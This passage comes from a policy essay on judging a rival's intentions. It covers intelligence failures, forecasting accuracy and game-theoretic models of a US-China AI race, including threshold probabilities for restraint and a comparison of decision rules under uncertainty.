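The agencies also erred in the opposite direction. American officials came to think Moscow was unlikely to strike first even if it believed an American attack was imminent, but Soviet leaders kept that option until 1980. Soviet officials saw from satellite photographs that American silos were poorly protected and close together, and concluded that the United States was planning to strike first.

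The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B's criticisms and argues that mirror-imaging still harms American assessments. That may be true even though Team B's conclusions were often wrong. Team B attributed Soviet caution less to prudence than to a calculation that the balance of power was not yet favourable. An analyst who reads caution that way needs to name other behaviour that would change her mind.

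Team B's experience is also a warning for people who estimate China's AI intentions from Party texts. Soviet ideology held that the country could survive a nuclear war, but the officials who said so in public did not believe it.

### What leaders notice and what agencies count

Leaders may not use the same evidence as their intelligence services. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied this difference in a 2013 article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, and then in a book, *Knowing the Adversary*. She read more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three cases: Britain's views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration's views of the Soviet Union, and the second Reagan administration's views of the Soviet Union.

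She compared three explanations of how people judge a rival. They might go by its military strength, or by costly actions such as invasions and treaties. The cases best supported her own explanation, that leaders rely on their existing beliefs and vivid personal experience, while intelligence services rely on what they know best, usually weapons.

After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, had the impression that "here was a man who could be relied upon". His military chiefs, who were counting German forces instead, had estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. In November 1938 the British military attaché in Berlin predicted war in the autumn of 1939, when he expected the German army to be at its most efficient, and he was right to within weeks.

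The American cases show how differently officials can read the same events. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, saw Soviet interventions abroad as opportunism, while his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw them as evidence of hostile plans. The invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 drastically changed Carter's view. Reagan's view changed because of his private meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev and Gorbachev's major concessions, but those concessions did not change the mind of his defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger.

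Yarhi-Milo did not set out to test whether any of these people were right. In hindsight, Chamberlain's trust in his own impressions was a disaster, while Reagan's view of Gorbachev has held up much better than Weinberger's. Three cases, all of democracies judging dictatorships, cannot show how often personal impressions succeed, but they do show that the arithmetic of costly signals is a better guide to how officials should revise their estimates than to how they actually do. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping may each give more weight to their meeting in Shenzhen than to any count of the other's chips.

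American intelligence analysts made a subtler mistake when they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future Soviet forces, then used the projected forces as evidence of those intentions. An analyst of Chinese AI could easily do the same. If she assumes that China is racing to AGI, she may add secret data centres to her estimate of its computing power, then cite the total as evidence of a race.

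### Keeping score

People remember the Cuba estimate because it was wrong. To find out how good analysts usually are, researchers need large sets of forecasts, including the routine ones that came true, and a way to score them.

Researchers look in particular at forecasters' calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives an 80 per cent chance happen about 80 per cent of the time. She discriminates well if she gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The Brier score is a common measure that combines the two. It is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

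Suppose four forecasters estimate the probability of the same 100 events, half of which happen. One says 50 per cent every time. The other three agree on which 50 events are likely and which 50 are not. Of the events they think likely, 40 happen, and of the rest, 10 do. These three forecasters differ only in the probabilities they assign.

| Probabilities given | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
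|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | Perfect | None | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% | Perfect | Good | 0.16 |
| 100% or 0% | Overconfident | Good | 0.20 |
| 60% or 40% | Underconfident | Good | 0.20 |

The score is the calibration error, minus the discrimination, plus a term for how evenly the outcomes were split. For the overconfident forecaster that is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20. She could improve it to 0.16 by saying 80 and 20 per cent instead of 100 and 0. The forecaster who always says 50 per cent cannot improve her score this way, because she cannot tell which events are more likely. A government that wants to know whether a rival will keep an AI limit should worry more about poor discrimination than poor calibration, since calibration is easier to correct.

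The best-known evidence that political experts forecast poorly comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over many years, he collected probability forecasts from academics, officials, journalists and other specialists, and found that as a group they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. The worst forecasters were "hedgehogs", who knew one big idea and stretched it to cover new cases. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them, did better. Yarhi-Milo also uses the hedgehog image, for intelligence services that judge intentions through weapons counts.

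Later results were more encouraging. Between 2011 and 2015, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies ran a forecasting tournament on world events. The winning team, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers's Good Judgment Project, trained volunteers in probability, had some of them work in groups, and gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records. Its best forecasters kept doing well in later years, so luck probably doesn't explain their success. Jeffrey Friedman and his colleagues used this project's forecasts for their study of rounding.

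In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied work closer to that of intelligence officials than tournament volunteers' answers are. They scored forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports and found that both calibration and discrimination were very good. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, like that of the forecaster in the table who said 60 when she could have said 80. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy.

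Mandel and Barnes's results do not necessarily contradict Tetlock's. Intelligence analysts largely choose which predictions to put in a report, and may leave out the ones they find hopeless, while Tetlock's experts had to answer the questions he set. An official who asks whether China would exploit an American pause also sets the question, so her analysts' record on predictions they chose themselves may overstate how accurately they can answer her.

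### From weeks to years

The forecasts in Friedman's rounding study covered 76 days on average, and governments seldom change course that quickly. Even if a rival has a 20 per cent chance of changing its AI policy each year, the chance that it does so within 76 days is under 5 per cent. Someone who always predicts no change will score very well on such questions without understanding the rival, but at that yearly rate a prediction of no change over five years would probably be wrong.

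A good short-range record is still evidence that a forecaster weighs news sensibly, does not exaggerate and notices when an organisation is about to act. Those skills should help her judge a rival's current intentions, because budgets, orders and deadlines produce events within months. They probably help with future intentions too, but tournaments lasting a few years cannot show how much.

Direct evidence of analysts' skill at long-range forecasting would take a very long time to collect. Suppose an analyst gives an 80 per cent chance to each of 20 events, when events of that kind happen 60 per cent of the time. She has only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing 16 or more of them happen, so 20 independent forecasts would usually reveal her overconfidence. But if each forecast covers five years and she makes them one after another, the test takes a century. She could make all 20 at once, but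 then a single event, such as a new leader in Beijing, might determine most of the outcomes.

### What a fair test would need

AI policy produces events that forecasters could be scored on. These questions would all have had clear answers by the end of November 2026.

| Question | Opening date | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will Washington agree to license the H20 chip for China by the end of 2025? | 1 May 2025 | Yes |
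| Will China's draft five-year plan mention AGI? | 1 January 2026 | Yes |
| Will the two governments announce a channel for AI incidents by the end of September? | 1 June 2026 | Yes |
| Will China let its suspension of the mineral export ban lapse on 27 November? | 17 November 2026 | No |

This set would be an unfair test because the questions were chosen after the answers were known. Three of the four are memorable because something changed. A forecaster who gave every change a 10 per cent chance would have a Brier score of 0.61, far worse than the 0.25 earned by saying 50 per cent each time. On a list full of changes that never happened, the same forecaster would score very well. For a fair test, somebody other than the forecasters has to write the questions in advance, fix the closing dates and define exactly what counts as a yes. The forecasters then have to give numerical probabilities,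 and the organisers have to publish all the scores.

The scores also need to be compared with at least a simple baseline, such as always predicting "no change" or using the rate at which similar policies have changed in the past. If specialists with access to secret intelligence cannot predict a rival's AI decisions better than that baseline, their estimates add little to a government's choice of strategy.

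Estimates of a rival's aims are harder to score than forecasts of its decisions. Even if China led in AI in 2030, that would not prove that American agencies had understood its motives. They could instead forecast whether Beijing will announce a national AGI project by a certain date, or concentrate more than 100,000 advanced chips at one site. They would also have to state in advance how likely each event would be if China were racing and if it were not, because otherwise a correct forecast would show only that they could predict the event.

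An AI forecasting system could answer the same questions, and far more of them than a human team could. The organisers would need to use questions that close after the system's training data end and keep later documents out of its searches. Otherwise, a high score might reflect memory or looked-up answers rather than forecasting skill.

Intelligence agencies will not want to publish current estimates of what a rival is about to do, partly because the rival could change its behaviour to mislead them. The agencies could instead file their forecasts with an independent body and release the scores a year or two later. Short-range questions would produce a useful record fairly quickly, but a five-year question opened in December 2026 will not close until December 2031.

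## When the answer changes which strategy to choose

A government choosing an AI strategy now cannot wait until 2031 to learn how good its analysts are. But it needs their estimate of the rival's intentions only if a different estimate would lead to a different choice. If either restraint or pressing ahead were better whatever the rival intended, officials could choose without first agreeing on those intentions.

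### Options that are best against any rival

Game theorists call an option dominant if it gives the better result whatever the other side does. Many people who want the United States to race think racing is dominant because it gains the country a valuable lead if China holds back and keeps it from falling behind if China races. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" (quoted in the 2026 forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). People often compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is dominant for each side, although both would prefer that neither raced.

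The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) do not defend these assumptions, but argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

The first danger is war. A system that could defeat a nuclear deterrent would threaten every other nuclear power, giving them reason to attack the data centres before it was finished. A racing state could avoid this only if its rival did not understand the technology, could not detect the project, or still expected to win. But the case for racing assumes that the rival does understand the technology, and a project that size is unlikely to go undetected. The rival would still expect to win only if the race were so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Good security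 would not prevent an attack, because a rival that could not steal the technology would have more reason to destroy it.

The second danger is losing control of the system. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that a system would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too fast for others to catch up, which would also leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of such a system could dominate their own country, even in a democracy.

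Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if the other holds back and racing if the other races. A state should therefore race only if the probability of the rival's cooperation falls below a critical level. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 2 and 0 if only one defects. As printed, the 2 goes to the state that cooperates alone, which would make cooperation dominant and contradict their argument. If the 2 goes to the defector instead, cooperation is better when:

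10p > 2p + (1 − p), so p > 0.11

A government with these payoffs should hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably race. In another of their examples, the threshold is much higher. American leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that building superintelligence would end in loss of control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, building is the safer choice unless they are more than 90 per cent sure that China will hold back.

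Katzke and Futerman accept that a realist government would build in that case. They hope verification would raise its confidence in the rival, since the huge data centres needed for superintelligence would be hard to hide. They acknowledge that more efficient methods, or training spread across many sites, would make hiding easier. They also suggest that two governments might need little verification if each knew the other was rational. That seems too optimistic, because in a trust dilemma a rational government will race if it doubts its rival will hold back.

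### When pausing is best even if the rival races

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further and find conditions under which a state should pause even if its rival races. In their model, one of two states eventually builds superintelligence, and a state is more likely to win if it races. There is no catastrophe if the winner paused to make the superintelligence safe, but there is a 15 per cent chance of one that harms both states if the winner raced. A safe win is worth 1 and the catastrophe is a loss of C.

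Suppose a state would win with probability P if both sides made the same choice. It should pause even against a racing rival if:

C ≥ [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (eᴮ − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s = 0.85 is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, W is the share of the prize that the loser does not get, and B measures how much racing helps a state win. The next table applies this formula, and the corresponding one for a rival that pauses, to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) in which speed matters a good deal (B = 1.5).

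| Chance of winning if both make the same choice | Cost above which a state should pause if its rival pauses | Cost above which it should pause even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 88% | Any cost | 1.4 |
| 12% | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Evenly matched states should both race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each should do whatever it expects the other to do, so the rival's intentions matter. Above 8.9 times, each should pause regardless of what it expects.

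A state that is well ahead has more reason to pause. A state with an 88 per cent chance of winning an even contest would still win 62 per cent of the time if it paused while its rival raced, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 15 per cent to about 6. If the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, and the rival should race whatever the leader does. The leader can then choose without intelligence about the rival's plans, though it should expect the rival to race. This result is especially relevant to the United States, which is ahead.

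But the argument replaces an estimate of the rival's intentions with estimates of catastrophe that may be no easier to make. Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers gave very bad outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance. They also make B smaller when it is less certain that superintelligence is possible. In their formulas, however, somebody always builds it, so a smaller B means that speed has less effect on who wins. Halving B lowers the 8.9 to 2.2, and nobody knows which value is closer to the truth.

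They argue that governments increasingly recognise how much harm losing control would do, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes expert letters, opinion polls, new safety institutes and President Biden's order on AI safety. Trump revoked that order, which shows that official concern can also decline.

### The realist reply

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, responded to calls for a ban on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba's plans to build it. The institute warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel and colleagues).

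A model published by RAND shows when this reply is right. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose a steady or an accelerated approach. The first to reach AGI receives A and the second receives B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost, c, for the extra danger. A steady country has a probability x of coming first against one that accelerates, and x is below one half. Accelerating is dominant if:

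(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while the other does not. If accelerating raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, and coming first is worth 10 more than coming second, the gain is 2. With a shared loss of 1, each country should accelerate whatever the other does. If the loss is 4, restraint is better when the probability that the rival will hold back exceeds 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. If the loss is 10, the threshold is 0.2.

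However large the harm, the threshold never reaches zero. If the rival is certain to accelerate, both countries suffer the full harm regardless, so holding back only lowers a country's chance of coming first. Roussel and colleagues reach a different result because, in their model, a careful country that wins prevents the catastrophe. Much of the disagreement between people who favor racing and their critics is therefore about whether one country's caution makes anyone safer while the other races. Engineers may know more about that than specialists on Chinese or American intentions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding shared existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

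In the model in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, how bad it would be to lose doesn't affect whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. Suppose winning is worth 1, an AI catastrophe is worth −9, and whoever builds superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing one. If losing the race is worth −1, a government should hold back once it thinks there is a 44 per cent chance that its rival will. If losing is worth −5, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. Cooperation remains possible in both cases, but in the second a government needs much better evidence of its rival's intentions.

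### The threshold probability

In these models, either option can be the best choice whatever the rival does, but only under some assumptions about the technology and the value of winning. Under others, the best choice depends on what the rival is likely to do.

| | Rival restrains | Rival presses ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 10 | −20 |
| Pressing ahead | 2 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the rival restrains, restraint is better when:

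10p − 20(1 − p) > 2p, so p > 0.71

The threshold probability is high because being exploited would do much more harm than mutual restraint would do good. Officials should press ahead whether the rival is 30 or 60 per cent likely to show restraint, so they can stop arguing over those estimates. A disagreement between 65 and 80 per cent matters because the threshold lies between them.

They may disagree even more about the payoffs. The example assigns a payoff of 0 when both sides press ahead, which Katzke and Futerman would consider far too generous because it leaves out war and loss of control. Changing that figure moves the threshold a long way.

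| Result if both press ahead | Probability of rival restraint needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −10 | 0.56 |
| −15 | 0.38 |
| −20 | Any probability above zero |

If the result of a race is worse than −20, restraint is dominant. An official who thinks a race would be that dangerous doesn't need to trust China to favour restraint. If pressing ahead while China held back were worth more than 10, pressing ahead would be dominant. Two officials who seem to be arguing about China's intentions may really disagree about how dangerous a race would be.

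### Where the decision rules disagree

With the original payoffs, the decision rule affects which strategy to choose only for some probability ranges. A Bayesian official who has only a probability range might use its midpoint. Other officials might apply maximin or minimax regret to the expected results across the range, or ignore probabilities and apply those rules to the payoffs alone.

| Probability of rival restraint | Midpoint estimate | Minimax regret | Maximin |
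|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.60 | Press ahead | Press ahead | Press ahead |
| 0.60 to 0.85 | Restrain | Restrain | Press ahead |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | Restrain | Restrain | Restrain |
| No probabilities used | Not available | Press ahead | Press ahead |

The first and third ranges lie entirely on one side of the threshold, so every rule that uses the range gives the same answer. The rules disagree for the range from 0.60 to 0.85 because it includes the threshold. At its midpoint, 0.725, restraint has the higher expected value, 1.75 against 1.45 for pressing ahead. Maximin favours pressing ahead, because at the bottom of the range pressing ahead is worth 1.2 and restraint −2.

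If the true probability is 0.60, a government that chose restraint gives up 3.2. If it is 0.85, a government that pressed ahead gives up 3.8. Restraint therefore has the smaller maximum regret. With two options and two possible rival responses, minimax regret always leads to the same choice as using the midpoint of the range. In this example, officials therefore only have to decide whether the midpoint or the bottom of the range must exceed 0.71 before they choose restraint.

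Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed the theory behind using the bottom of the range in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that they published in revised form in 1989. Starting from Ellsberg's urns, they suggested that a person who knows too little to settle on one probability may consider a whole set of them. She then judges each bet by its lowest expected value across the set and picks the bet with the highest such value.

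They showed that this behaviour follows from a few conditions on a person's choices. The most distinctive is uncertainty aversion. If a player is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from an urn with an unknown mix of the two, she should like tossing a coin to choose the colour at least as much as either bet. The coin gives her an exact 50 per cent chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

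Gilboa and Schmeidler also weakened the usual independence condition, which is related to Savage's sure-thing principle. Under their version, a person who prefers one bet to another must still prefer it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a certain payoff. Her preference may change if they are mixed with another uncertain bet, because that bet could act as a hedge. A person who meets these and some more ordinary conditions chooses as if applying their rule.

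The rule is the same as Bayesian analysis if the set contains only one probability, and it is maximin without probabilities if the set contains every probability from zero to one. The rule also corresponds to Ellsberg's index with no weight on the best estimate. An official who used the index with the midpoint as her best estimate would choose restraint in the disputed range only if her confidence in that estimate exceeded 0.91.

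In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set of probabilities comes from a person's choices, so a wide set may reflect caution as well as ignorance. The theorem does not show that 0.60 to 0.85 is the right range for any particular rival. An official using the rule still has to defend the bottom figure, 0.60, because in a close case it determines which strategy the rule selects.

### A rival that reacts

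So far we have assumed that the rival is equally likely to show restraint whatever the government does. But a government offers restraint partly to change the rival's behaviour. Suppose the rival would show restraint with probability 0.6 if the government pressed ahead, and 0.8 if the government held back.

Restraint: 10 × 0.8 − 20 × 0.2 = 4

Pressing ahead: 2 × 0.6 = 1.2

An official who used 0.6 for both would have valued restraint at −2 and pressed ahead. She needs the probability that the rival will show restraint if her government does, which can be much higher than the probability that it will show restraint anyway.

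A government's influence over its rival can even make a dominant option the wrong choice. If the payoff for pressing ahead against a restrained rival were 12 instead of 2, pressing ahead would be better in both columns of the table. But if the rival restrains 80 per cent of the time after restraint and only 20 per cent after pressing ahead, restraint would still be worth 4 and pressing ahead only 2.4. This applies only if the rival sees what the government does and responds to it. If both sides committed in secret at the same time, pressing ahead would be better.

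An official can fix the table by listing the rival's possible reactions instead of its actions, because the probabilities of those reactions don't depend on her choice.

| How the rival reacts | Probability | Result of restraint | Result of pressing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains either way | 0.6 | 10 | 2 |
| Restrains only if the other side does | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Presses ahead either way | 0.2 | −20 | 0 |
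| Restrains only under pressure | 0 | −20 | 2 |

The expected values are again 4 and 1.2. The last row represents the view of some hawks that China makes concessions only under pressure. If the second row's probability of 0.2 were moved to that row, restraint would be worth −2 and pressing ahead 1.6. Evidence about how the rival responded to earlier offers and threats can help officials decide between those rows. Without probabilities, maximin and minimax regret both still favour pressing ahead, so the larger table helps only officials who are willing to estimate them.

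Abraham and colleagues include such reactions in a second version of their model, which runs over many rounds until someone develops AGI. Each country starts with the steady approach, but if either accelerates, both accelerate from then on. This threat can keep both countries on the steady approach even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

For example, suppose a country gains 2 if it alone is accelerating when AGI arrives, and the shared danger takes away 1. In each round without AGI, a country earns 1 if both are steady, 0.5 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, a country that breaks the arrangement gains 1.1 at first but loses 5.5 through the danger and lower later earnings. If the chance is 80 per cent, it gains 1.8 and loses only about 1.1. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems distant.

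This depends on both countries being able to detect acceleration, and on steady development benefiting them more than a race would in the meantime. The second condition is doubtful, because companies that improve their models faster may also earn more before anyone reaches AGI.

### What intelligence is worth

An agency that could say for certain what the rival would do would let the government choose restraint in one case and pressing ahead in the other. In the original example, with a probability of 0.725 that the rival restrains, the expected result with such intelligence is:

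0.725 × 10 + 0.275 × 0 = 7.25

Without perfect intelligence, the government's best choice is restraint, worth 1.75. Perfect intelligence adds 5.5, far more than the 0.3 difference between the two options. It would add only 1 if the probability were 0.95, because the government would already choose correctly almost every time.

Real evidence is worth less than perfect intelligence. On the earlier figures for data-centre inspections, a government that requested inspections and chose its strategy based on the response would gain 2.7 on average, about half the value of perfect intelligence. Waiting for a speech promising to comply would gain it about 0.2. An official can compare these gains with the losses from delay.

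All this assumes that the rival's plan is settled. If the rival may instead change its position each year, as in the simple switching model, knowledge of its present plan quickly loses value. Suppose a government is 72.5 per cent sure that its rival is now willing to restrain itself, but needs to know whether the rival will do so in five years.

| Yearly chance that the rival switches | Value of knowing its present intention |
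|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 |
| 5% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 0 |

If the yearly chance of switching is 10 per cent, a rival known to be willing today has only a 66 per cent chance of being willing in five years. That is below the threshold, so the government would press ahead whatever the spy reported. The spy's report has no value once the yearly chance of switching exceeds about 8 per cent.

A government should therefore pay much more to discover a fixed plan than one that is likely to change. If the rival's plan is likely to change, the money may do more good spent on talks or inspections. In the earlier example, raising the rival's probability of reciprocating from 0.6 to 0.8 added 2.8 to the best expected result, and this gain did not depend on the rival's government having already decided what to do.

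### An option that nobody chooses

Minimax regret has an odd weakness that appears when officials add a third option. Suppose they consider a grand bargain in which both countries dismantle their largest AI data centres. It would be worth 30 if the rival also held back and −40 if it cheated. The officials have no probabilities, so they calculate each option's regret in both cases.

| Option | Regret if rival restrains | Regret if rival presses ahead | Largest regret |
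|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pressing ahead | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Grand bargain | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Under this rule, the officials reject the grand bargain and choose restraint. Before the bargain was added to the list, the largest regrets were 20 for restraint and 8 for pressing ahead, so they would have chosen to press ahead. Adding an option they reject has reversed their choice between the other two.

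If Congress would never approve the bargain, it is hard to see why mentioning it should change American policy. An adviser who wanted restraint could get it by adding a proposal with no chance of approval to the briefing. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such reversals as the way perceived ambiguity shows up in people's choices. That may describe how people choose, but it doesn't give a government a good reason to let a rejected option decide its policy.

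A Bayesian avoids this problem, but she might choose the grand bargain, since it has the best expected result of the three strategies at any probability above 0.59. If the officials had been willing to use the range from 0.60 to 0.85, both maximin and minimax regret would have led them to the bargain too. Even with a range, however, adding other strategies to the list can still reverse the choice under minimax regret.

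Maximin has a different fault because it considers only the state with the lowest payoffs, however low they are. Puppe and Schlag (2006) point out that this is a central objection to the rule. If the value of mutual restraint in the original example rose from 10 to 1,000, an official using maximin without probabilities would still press ahead. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studies the conditions that different decision rules satisfy when no probabilities are available.

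Puppe and Schlag found that Milnor's conditions do not always require this. If every possible result in one state is worse than every possible result in the others, ignoring the bad state also satisfies them. In the original example, the results are −20 or 0 if the rival presses ahead, and 10 or 2 if it restrains. If no other results were possible, an official could satisfy Milnor's conditions by comparing only the 10 and the 2 and choosing restraint, so the conditions would allow opposite policies.

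### How much false precision costs

The Bayesian's weakness is that her choice may depend on estimating a rival's future conduct more precisely than anyone can. In the disputed range, she chooses restraint because the midpoint, 0.725, is just above the threshold of 0.714. If the analysts had put the top of the range at 0.82 instead of 0.85, the midpoint would have been 0.71 and she would have pressed ahead.

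Small errors near the threshold do little harm, though. If she chooses restraint at an estimate of 0.725 and the true probability is 0.70, her choice is only 0.4 worse than the alternative. If the true probability is 0.40, it is 8.8 worse. Reporting a single number when the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.40 to 0.95 is therefore more dangerous than reporting 0.72 instead of 0.70.

The rules that use ranges also depend on precise numbers. With a range from 0.70 to 0.95, the midpoint favours restraint by a wide margin, but maximin favours pressing ahead because the bottom of the range is slightly below the threshold. A government that used maximin would give up a possible gain of 6.6 to avoid a possible shortfall of 0.4, and its most pessimistic analyst's estimate would determine its policy.

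Giving extra weight to the bottom of the range is easier to justify if the bad result is irreversible and the alternative is safe. Being overtaken in AI might be irreversible, but pressing ahead is safe only if the race itself carries little danger. Officials who worry about both being overtaken and the dangers of the race should include loss of control in the payoffs before choosing a rule. If the payoff when both sides press ahead is −15, the threshold falls to 0.38, and every rule that uses the range from 0.60 to 0.85 favours restraint.

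Minimax regret without probabilities is the weakest rule here, because the official who lists the options can change its answer by adding or removing one. Maximin without probabilities is more consistent but ignores the possible gains from restraint. If officials have enough evidence for even a rough range of probabilities, both rules leave that evidence unused. A Bayesian estimate with a stated range seems the better starting point, provided officials test whether the choice of strategy changes at either end of the range.

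If the choice of strategy does depend on the answer, a government can do more than improve its estimates. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, so that it can avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. They recommend this instead of racing to AGI or restricting progress towards it.

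Such defences could also make restraint less risky. If they reduced the loss from being exploited from 20 to 8, the threshold would fall from 0.71 to 0.50. With a range of 0.60 to 0.85, even an official using maximin would then choose restraint, because the lowest expected result would be 2.8 for restraint and 1.2 for pressing ahead. The defences would cost money, and a rival might mistake some of them for preparations to race. If this mistake made the rival much less likely to hold back, the government would be better protected against exploitation but no closer to mutual restraint.
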